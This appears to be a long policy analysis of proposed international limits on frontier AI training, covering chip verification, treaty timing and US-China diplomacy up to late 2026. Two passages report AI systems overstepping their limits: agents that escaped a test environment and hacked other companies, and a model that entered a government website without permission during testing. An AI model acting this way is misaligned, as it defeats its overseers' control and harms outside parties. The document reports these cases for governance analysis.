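A country suspected of cheating has five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then order an inspection, and the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb the facilities involved, even in countries that never joined. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before it goes.

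### What Congress would have to pass and pay for

In the United States, much of this needs new law. Congress would have to authorise the limits on companies, as it did in 1998 to carry out the treaty banning chemical weapons. The draft also requires each country to create or empower an agency that can penalise people for prohibited research, and to change its laws where necessary.

American courts could object to the research ban. Since 1946, US law has treated some nuclear information as secret even when a private citizen discovers it. Courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. A ban on AI research would restrict far more private work than the nuclear rules do.

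The United States and China would pay for the technical body, their own inspectors, and moving small clusters into monitored buildings. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but if the US government took the chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion.

The executive branch can already take some action on AI without Congress. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials assessed its capabilities. Those powers affected who could use finished models. They probably would not let a president cap training at home or give Chinese inspectors access to American data centres. The draft therefore protects better against a dishonest partner than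 against inaction by Congress.

### When the limits would end

Finke examined how governments might decide to relax a cap on training. None of the eight past agreements or families of agreements in the study set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set a duration or a way for a dissatisfied member to leave.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

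1. Accuracy: the condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to manipulate the result.
2. Sovereignty: a government can still leave if it changes its mind about AI.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

No option does well on all four.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
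|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and public preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke proposes letting governments sign before they have settled the conditions. The cap lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If members cannot agree on them by then, they can extend the cap for two years or end it. A member can also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond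 if an outsider started to catch up.

The two proposals differ in whether their limits survive a deadlock. Finke's cap expires after five years unless governments agree to renew it, and every five-year period includes a US presidential election. The limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues last indefinitely unless both powers agree to relax them. But the technical body can tighten a limit in an emergency for only 30 days without the council's approval, so a deadlocked council would leave the same limit in force while better algorithms made it less effective.

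Finke's ranking of the criteria depends on governments being as worried about AI as they were about nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care more about keeping control and less about measuring the danger accurately, so they would probably want an agreement that was easier to leave.

### Checking how countries use their chips

Either cap works only if inspectors can tell a forbidden training run from ordinary use of an existing model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) estimates how feasible various verification methods are and how long they would take to design and introduce.

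| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A register of AI chips, their owners and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Chips that show their location by responding to signals | High | 2–4 years |
| Repeating parts of a declared training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A tamper-proof monitoring device attached to each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

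The second method would limit the connections between chips so that they could still run existing models but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. During such a run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while chips that answer users' questions mostly need to send text to the outside world. Inspectors could therefore put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They could check this arrangement by examining the cables and using cameras, without seeing any code. The method could fail if developers learn to train over slow connections, and it could also interfere with legitimate uses such as making videos.

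To check a declared training run, a computer that both sides trust would repeat small parts of it and compare the results. This requires a data centre that both countries trust to keep their secrets. The last method in the table puts a small processor in a sealed case with each AI chip. The processor records or restricts what the chip does, and the case disables the chip if anyone opens it.

Verification methods that are quick to introduce tend to need more cooperation. A register is simple, but foreign inspectors have to enter data centres to check it. More advanced devices would need less access, but they take years to develop. In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on them since an estimate published in 2024. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers bans on research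 and warns that work on verifying these bans could also teach people how to evade them.

The ratings in Scher and Thiergart's survey assume strong worldwide political will, similar to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The survey is useful evidence that engineers could verify compliance with an agreement if governments wanted one badly enough, but it doesn't resolve pessimists' doubts that governments will want one that badly or for that long.

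Events in July 2026 made such political will a little easier to imagine. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI progress, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI progress. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and noted that the employees wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not start one now. These are the views of people in the industry, though, not of governments.

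### What delay could cost

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to later. Its test case is a system similar to the one in the November 2025 draft, which Barnett worked on.

Delay could make the technical task harder. Chips may spread to so many places, legally or through smuggling, that nobody can find enough of them. Developers may learn to combine many small clusters for one training run. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to the estimates Barnett cites. At those rates, developers could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within the draft's main limit about 4 to 15 months after R1's release.

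A dangerous model would be harder to control once it existed. It might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading openly available models fit into about a terabyte, small enough for a portable hard drive. A company could say it had deleted such a model, but it would have no known way to prove that no copies remained. Governments would then have to monitor how people used even small clusters of chips, which is why Barnett thinks they need to act before anyone trains such a model.

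Political obstacles could grow too. People may come to depend on AI at work or for companionship, and investors will have spent more money expecting continued progress. AI companies will have more to spend on lobbying. If more countries learn to build frontier models, more governments will have to agree. A war between the United States and China could end talks.

Barnett considers some of the political obstacles reversible, including company influence and a government's refusal to allow inspections. But algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo, so even temporary political dysfunction could do lasting damage. For example, a legislature that overcame years of gridlock could pass strict limits on training, but it could not remove every copy of a model that had already been published.

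Barnett recommends that governments take some steps now, because there may be no obvious warning before it is too late. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small users to rent computing instead of buying chips, and fund research on monitoring. They could also exchange information with each other about large data centres and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. These steps do not commit a government to a halt, and they are much less burdensome than a cap on training.

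### Could a treaty arrive in time?

START, the treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. The two governments signed it in 1991, and it took effect in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. For more typical treaties, Kelley and Pevehouse's averages suggest that the Senate takes nearly four years to give its approval after the United States signs, and it never approves some of them.

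The table shows when an AI agreement might start working if talks began in January 2027. Each timetable includes the 120 days the draft allows for declaring clusters. The negotiating times in the last two rows and the approval time in the last row are illustrative assumptions.

| Timetable | Negotiation | From signature to entry into force | Clusters declared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pace as START | 9 years | 3 years | 2039 |
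| Average delay in Washington | 2 years | Nearly 4 years | 2033 |
| Emergency | 6 months | 3 months | 2028 |

AI could change a great deal before the slower negotiations finish. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Some forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. An agreement that took as long as START would come too late for any of these dates. One that took an average amount of time might just arrive in time for the latest date, and an emergency agreement could arrive in time for all but the earliest.

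Governments can start some of the work before a treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path that begins with a joint declaration, information sharing and research on verification. The United States and China would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports and announce large training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. A US president could agree to much of the early work without the Senate, and it would shorten the later negotiations. But the limits come near the end of this path, so starting quickly does not guarantee that they will be in place before the danger arrives.

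### Objections and replies

A country could train AI in secret. Smugglers may already have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China, according to Scher and colleagues. They argue that sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a small city, and that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000. They are less sure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Their proposal also relies on informants, since even a secret project employs many people.

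This reply is stronger against very large training runs than against small violations. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, but a run a hundred times larger would take more than three years, which gives informants time to come forward. A country that openly broke the agreement could use a data centre with 100,000 H100s to pass the limit in under three hours and complete the larger run in about 12 days. Other countries would have little time to stop it, and Scher and colleagues concede that this risk is greater if existing chips are kept rather than destroyed.

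Others may object that a limit on computing will not work for long if models keep needing less of it. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, after three years they could train an equally capable model in about 27 days. The ban on research is meant to prevent such gains, though Scher and colleagues admit that it would normally be a bad idea. They expect it to slow progress because most researchers obey the law and need funding. But it might miss a small group with a new method that does not need many chips, and interviews would be of little use if AI systems did the research.

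The agreement could also give governments too much power. Officials who track chips and researchers to prevent superintelligence could use the same information against their critics. Scher and colleagues respond that without an agreement, the first superintelligence could put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They also suggest legal limits on what inspectors may do. Their comparison is less persuasive to anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away, because the surveillance would begin immediately.

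A long halt would also sacrifice medical, scientific and economic benefits. People could still use existing models, and the draft allows research on specific uses such as drug discovery and self-driving cars. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose some useful abilities and that the United States would give up its lead. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies the loss. A government that put the chance at one in a million could understand the argument and still refuse to sign.

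### Where the agreement still needs goodwill

Some of the draft's features could work between governments that distrust each other completely. Each can watch the other's largest data centres by satellite without permission. Slow connections restrict training until someone replaces them, which cameras can detect. Because there are few chip factories, a few governments can deny chips to everyone else. These features still take goodwill to set up, but less afterwards.

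Inspections of undeclared sites require consensus on the Executive Council, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one at home, even when the other side suspects a violation. Refusing would look suspicious, and the other side could rely on its own spies, but a refusal would not prove a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspections were the model for these, requires a three-quarters vote of its governing council to stop an inspection that a member has requested. A similar rule would help here only if the Executive Council had more than two members.

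Threats of force have the same weakness. Members might sanction or even attack a small country that was building a forbidden data centre. Bombing one in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so neither country would find the threat very believable. Barnett acknowledges that leaders may be unwilling to enforce an agreement, but expects that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would also punish other countries for violations. However, later leaders might be less afraid and therefore less willing to enforce the agreement.

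Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option that their draft leaves out, in which the United States and China install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's large clusters. A new president who wanted to leave the agreement would then risk losing the chips that made leaving worthwhile. But installing the switches would require great trust, because a rival could use them during a dispute over Taiwan or trade.

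Funding is harder to secure in advance because Congress normally decides each year how much agencies can spend. A majority opposed to the agreement could leave it in force but stop paying the inspectors. Multi-year funding would reduce that risk, but Congress would have to approve that too.

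## What governments have agreed on AI since 2023

No two governments have agreed to limit frontier AI. Since 2023, governments have issued four summit declarations, written a convention on AI and human rights, and set up a scientific panel at the United Nations. In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Only the convention has to be ratified, so legislatures had almost no opportunity to block the other agreements. Something other than legislative opposition must therefore explain why most of these agreements are weak.

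| Agreement | Who joined | Binding? | What members have to do | Can others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | Nothing specific | There is little to check |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | No | Work out when a model's risks become severe | Yes, by whether they publish thresholds |
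| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | More than a dozen signatories, including the US, Britain and the EU | Yes, for those that ratify it | Protect people's rights when public bodies use AI | Partly, from members' own reports |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | No | Nothing specific | There is little to check |
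| UN panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Open to all UN members | No | Nothing | There is little to check |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No | Nothing, since its projects are voluntary | There is little to check |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The US and China | No | Hold talks and report incidents | Hardly, since unreported incidents may stay secret |
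| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | The US and China, by the American account | No | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | Hardly |

### Four summits

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and its main achievement was getting both China and the United States to sign that warning. Governments also asked for an international scientific report on AI safety, and a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full edition in January 2025. Governments kept their promise to produce the report, but doing so did not require any of them to change a law.

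At Seoul, governments took on the harder task of trying to agree, in time for the next summit, on the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. A rule that stops dangerous training has to define danger, so thresholds would have been a useful first step. China took part in the meeting but did not sign. The Paris summit nine months later produced no agreed thresholds. By then the French hosts had moved the focus from safety towards jobs, energy use and investment.

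The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government said the text was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and did not adequately address national security. Some critics suspected that Britain also wanted to stay close to Washington. Gridlock does not explain Britain's refusal, because the governing party had a majority of more than 150 seats in the House of Commons.

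A year later, in New Delhi, the United States signed the summit declaration. It had the same president, and the same party controlled Congress, so a change in domestic politics is unlikely to be the reason. The declaration's content is a more likely reason. The Paris statement was not demanding, but it called for more coordination of international AI governance, while the New Delhi declaration mostly listed voluntary projects. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, still told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. More countries signed than at any earlier summit, probably because the declaration committed them to so little.

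### The Council of Europe convention

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Members must make sure public bodies use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, people should be able to challenge the result when an AI system seriously affects their rights.

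The convention is looser about private companies. Each member chooses whether to apply the same duties to them or deal with the risks in some other way. A government could comply fully while its companies trained ever more powerful models. National defence falls outside the convention, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Members report their actions to a conference of all members, which cannot impose fines. The review of 224 treaty studies gives little reason to expect much from such oversight.

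Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it takes effect. None did so in the first year. Some delay is normal because governments must first check their existing laws, but in the United States polarisation is probably a bigger cause. The Biden administration signed in September 2024, four months before Donald Trump returned to office with a very different view of international rules on AI. This is the clearest case of turnover weakening an AI agreement, although the convention would not have limited frontier AI even with Senate approval.

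### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. When the assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. An advantage of working through the assembly is that the United States, the leading AI power, has no veto there, so a majority could appoint the panel over its objection. But the panel can only assess evidence and the dialogue can only discuss it, so the majority cannot make the United States follow the panel's advice.

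Before the dialogue met, Katy Knight, who heads an American charitable foundation, argued in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that the dialogue's final declaration would matter less than whether it left behind lasting ways to learn and coordinate, such as trusted channels for sharing news of incidents and independent capacity to test models. A few companies now hold most of the expertise and computing power, so governments depend on information from the firms they are trying to govern. The UN bodies could especially help poorer countries, which have few specialists of their own. But testing a frontier model requires access to it, which neither body can order a company to provide.

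In July 2026 China also launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Many governments therefore want to coordinate on AI to gain access to it, and a limit on frontier AI might reduce that access.

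### Talks in New York and a summit in Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials supported new talks, arguing that they would help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure how much the new channels would achieve.

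The new round began on 20 September in New York, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. They mainly discussed trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. Officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

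Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesperson as saying that the dialogue was the first on AI held under the two countries' arrangements for economic and trade talks. Placing AI there is practical because the same officials already meet often, but the AI talks could stop if the trade truce, which has needed repeated extensions, collapsed.

On 22 September, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, shortly before receiving Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But on 25 September, five days after the talks in New York, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

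The United States and China described the same agreement in slightly different words. The American text refers to a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use that name. But the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it could cause confusion later. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official might reasonably wonder whether an "SI incident" includes a failure of existing AI.

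As a result of the summit, the two countries also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Neither side announced a major breakthrough. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the attention to lower-level contacts looked like an attempt to make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders could. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who helped develop the idea of a ratification premium, was more cautious in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but valued AI so highly as a means of competing that they would find it hard to take strong action together.

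Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed the dialogue but said it must not move towards global governance. He apparently wanted talks that carried no obligation to act on them.

### What the incident channel leaves undefined

Nobody has said publicly which incidents the U.S. and Chinese governments must report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who will staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was also unclear what a notification would contain. Some of these details may exist in private, but companies would need to know them too, because they usually find out first when something goes wrong.

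An incident from June 2026 shows why the threshold matters. During an internal test, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The harm was small and did not affect China, so the United States might see nothing to report. But Chinese officials could reasonably want to know how a model entered a government system without permission, in case the same could happen to theirs.

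Each government also has reasons not to report incidents. A report may embarrass a leading company, reveal what its most advanced model can do, or show a rival which defences failed. The American government can also share only the incidents it knows about. Unless existing law already allows the government to make companies report incidents, Congress would have to pass a law requiring it. Gridlock could therefore weaken the channel, even though creating it needed no vote.

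EconoTimes cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the policy writer Christopher LaRoche, who worries that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A phone call alone may do little to prevent this. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese electricity network, and officials in Beijing think there is a 50 percent chance that Washington ordered it. Washington calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would make that call 90 percent of the time after a real accident and 60 percent after a deliberate attack, Beijing should lower its estimate only to 40 percent.

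The result changes if the two sides have agreed what evidence to send with an alert. Suppose Washington could supply convincing technical records 90 percent of the time after an accident, but only 10 percent of the time after an attack, because the records would be hard to fake. If Beijing received such records, its estimate of the chance of an attack should fall to 10 percent. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, expects cooperation to begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Deciding in advance which records are safe to share would be a good start and would not require either country to restrain its companies.

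A channel also works only if both governments use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China could likewise refuse to use the AI channel during a dispute over Taiwan, when a misunderstood incident would be most dangerous.

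### The meeting in Shenzhen

In a speech before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned against illusions about how far their interests differed.

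Three accounts of the meeting followed, and they do not match. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that they had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

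According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. These were Xi's wishes, and the agreement Xinhua reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

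The omission does not mean Bessent was wrong. Official summaries are short, and a promise about human control would be consistent with what Xi said in Shenzhen and with the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But Beijing has not made the promise in public, so other governments cannot quote its own words if the Chinese armed forces act differently.

Bessent's wording also varied within one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and finally that nobody should launch a major operation without a human involved. If a general ordered an attack and AI-controlled drones then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the last version but not the first.

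Even the strictest version does not specify how much the human has to do. An officer who must approve 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each one, which is rarely enough to check the evidence. The understanding also might not change much in practice, because a Pentagon directive updated in 2023 already required autonomous weapons to leave commanders an appropriate degree of human judgment over the use of force. Verification would be harder than for a training cap, because satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether a person or a program chose a target.

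### New chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule covers chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from chips they could not import. Disputes over chips remained unresolved after the meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

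These controls may affect frontier AI more than anything the two governments have agreed, because they limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for training. AsiaOne reports Bessent as saying that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the second-tier H200, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few while the country tried to build its own chips. The controls are also binding and carry penalties. An American administration can evidently act on AI quickly and without a new law when it wants to slow a rival.

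Bessent argued that competition over chips would not affect the understanding on military AI. There is some precedent for this in the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow kept a hotline while both were building more missiles. But chip controls could make a broader agreement harder. Xi made loosening them one of his main requests in September, and a government that cannot buy the best chips may suspect that any proposed limit on training is another way to keep it behind. The United States could, however, give China a reason to accept inspections by offering to relax the controls in return.

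Congress could make that bargain harder by writing the controls into law, because a president could then no longer offer to lift them without its consent.

### A change of tone in Beijing

China's leaders and state-backed media at first dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage. Their language then softened, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. On 24 September Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and guard together against AI misuse. Two days later, Vice-President Han Zheng told the UN that countries should develop AI for good.

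At the White House, Xi also spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg points out that speakers at the UN Security Council, including Bengio, had used almost the same words a day earlier. Xi may have been adopting language that other governments already liked rather than announcing a change in Chinese policy.

Such statements don't commit China to anything, and China benefits from looking like the more responsible power, especially to the countries it wants in its new organisation. A government can also believe that superintelligence is dangerous and still refuse an agreement that leaves it in second place, which is the obstacle Salib describes. A Chinese law that slowed the country's own leading companies, or an offer to let foreign inspectors into a data centre, would be better evidence of a change.

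### What best explains the record

Domestic dysfunction, rivalry between states, company power and weak international bodies could each explain why governments have agreed to so little. Considering each outcome separately makes it easier to tell these explanations apart.

| Outcome | Best explanation | Role of domestic dysfunction |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China both signed at Bletchley | The declaration cost nothing | None |
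| No thresholds after Seoul | Governments lost interest, and no international body could hold them to the task | Small |
| The US and Britain refused to sign in Paris | Each government disliked the text | Some in the US, where the presidency had just changed parties |
| Slow ratification of the convention | Normal legal delays, and turnover in the US | Substantial in the US |
| The UN panel went ahead | Majority voting in the General Assembly | None |
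| The US–China incident channel | Both countries fear an accident or a misunderstanding | None in agreeing to it, perhaps some in running it |
| No joint limit on frontier AI | Rivalry | Hard to observe |

Rivalry best explains the US–China results. Two competitors would probably cooperate where neither loses ground, as with an alert channel, and avoid limits on the technology they are competing over, which is close to what happened in the autumn of 2026. But rivalry does not explain why Britain and the United States, which are close allies, both refused to sign in Paris when China was willing to.

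Company power explains the record less well. On 23 September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for more than governments were offering. Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify them. Clement Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, was more worried that a few companies and countries would control the technology. Companies that want such different things cannot all be getting their way, and the chip controls went ahead even though Nvidia, the main American chip designer, lost customers in China because of them. But companies do have knowledge, and a government that learns about an incident only when a company reports it will run a poor alert channel, even if its leaders are sincere.

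International bodies are weak partly because of what governments want. The UN panel cannot inspect companies because UN member states never gave it that power, and the most powerful of them voted against appointing the panel. A stronger institution might have kept work on thresholds going after Seoul. But governments would have had to create it, and many would have been discouraged by the obstacles that Wilkinson and colleagues list in their work for Chatham House, such as fear of losing access to technology.

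A defender of the pessimistic argument could reply that dysfunction stops treaties from being proposed at all. If diplomats know that the Senate would never approve a treaty limiting AI, they will not propose one, and there will be no Senate rejection to observe. This is plausible, and the record since 2023 cannot rule it out. But it would be more convincing if the White House had wanted a treaty and given up. Instead, Kratsios rejected global governance on principle and Trump publicly opposed strong regulation, and a more cooperative Senate would not have changed their position.

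Polarisation is more likely to have shaped that position. The Biden administration signed the convention and supported work on safety thresholds, while its successor rejected international rules within weeks of taking office. America is therefore unreliable partly because its two parties want different things.

### Deals between leaders

The incident channel shows the appeal of agreements that leaders make themselves. The two governments went from a proposal to an announcement in less than a week, and no senator could delay the agreement, whereas the Council of Europe convention had no ratifications after a year. Until a treaty could be ready, agreements between leaders may be the only kind that Washington and Beijing can reach in time.

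But a leader can promise only what the executive already controls, and most of what a limit on frontier AI would require is outside that control. The agreement would also be as easy to drop as it was to make, because Trump or his successor could stop sending alerts without repealing a law or announcing a withdrawal. Neither country has built anything expensive that it would lose by leaving the channel.

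Shallow agreements sometimes lead to deeper ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and in August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The hotline may have contributed to the treaty, but both followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two leaders into wanting more cooperation. Without a similar scare, regular talks about AI could continue for years without leading to a deeper agreement.

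Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could use the meeting to publish a shared definition of a reportable incident, which would not need a vote in either country.

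## Coordination that depends less on national governments

An agreement between two leaders can avoid a hostile legislature, but both leaders still have to want it. Officials who test models, engineers who write technical standards, state legislators and AI companies can also bring countries' AI practices closer together. So far they have been better at spreading testing methods and written safety policies than at getting anyone to slow down.

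### The case for many separate efforts

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), a Brookings Institution paper, opposes creating a single global body for AI. It argues that such a body would be premature, because nobody knows how the technology will develop, and that bureaucracy and tension between the great powers would slow its work. It recommends a "network of networks" like the internet, where data can take another path if one cable fails. If one forum stalls, another can continue, and governments can see which efforts work.

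The main example cited is the G7, which took up AI in 2016 at Japan's suggestion. The OECD turned that work into principles that 44 countries adopted. In 2023 the G7 wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. By early 2025, 49 governments outside the G7 had joined a group supporting the code, and the OECD had designed a way for companies to report how they follow it.

Having many forums helps when only one needs to succeed. If five forums each have an independent 30 percent chance of producing a good method for testing models, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. But one major developer can defeat the purpose of a limit on frontier AI by ignoring it. If five developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent.

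Kerry and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that no broad consensus on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first, and they expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded countries.

| Route | Why practices become more alike | Who can enforce it | What it needs from a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institutes | Officials share methods | Nobody, unless national law gives them powers | Money and access to models |
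| Technical standards | Customers and laws ask for them | Customers, auditors and regulators | Often a law that refers to the standard |
| Middle powers | Companies want to sell there | Each country's regulators | Willingness to risk American or Chinese retaliation |
| California and EU laws | One policy is cheaper than several | State and EU authorities | Freedom from being overruled |
| Company promises | Companies copy one another and protect their reputations | Mostly public opinion | Legal permission to cooperate, and verification |

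### Testing institutes

In November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to test advanced AI. The network included the United States but not China. In its mission statement (2024), the network promised a new phase of cooperation on AI safety.

A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the change as part of a wider trend, since Britain's institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" and the American one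 had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new mandate is narrower, but a technical job with a neutral name may be easier for a new government to keep funding.

The network has since met in Seoul and published guidance on evaluating models, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. This useful work needed no treaty, but the guidance does not oblige any company to submit a model for testing.

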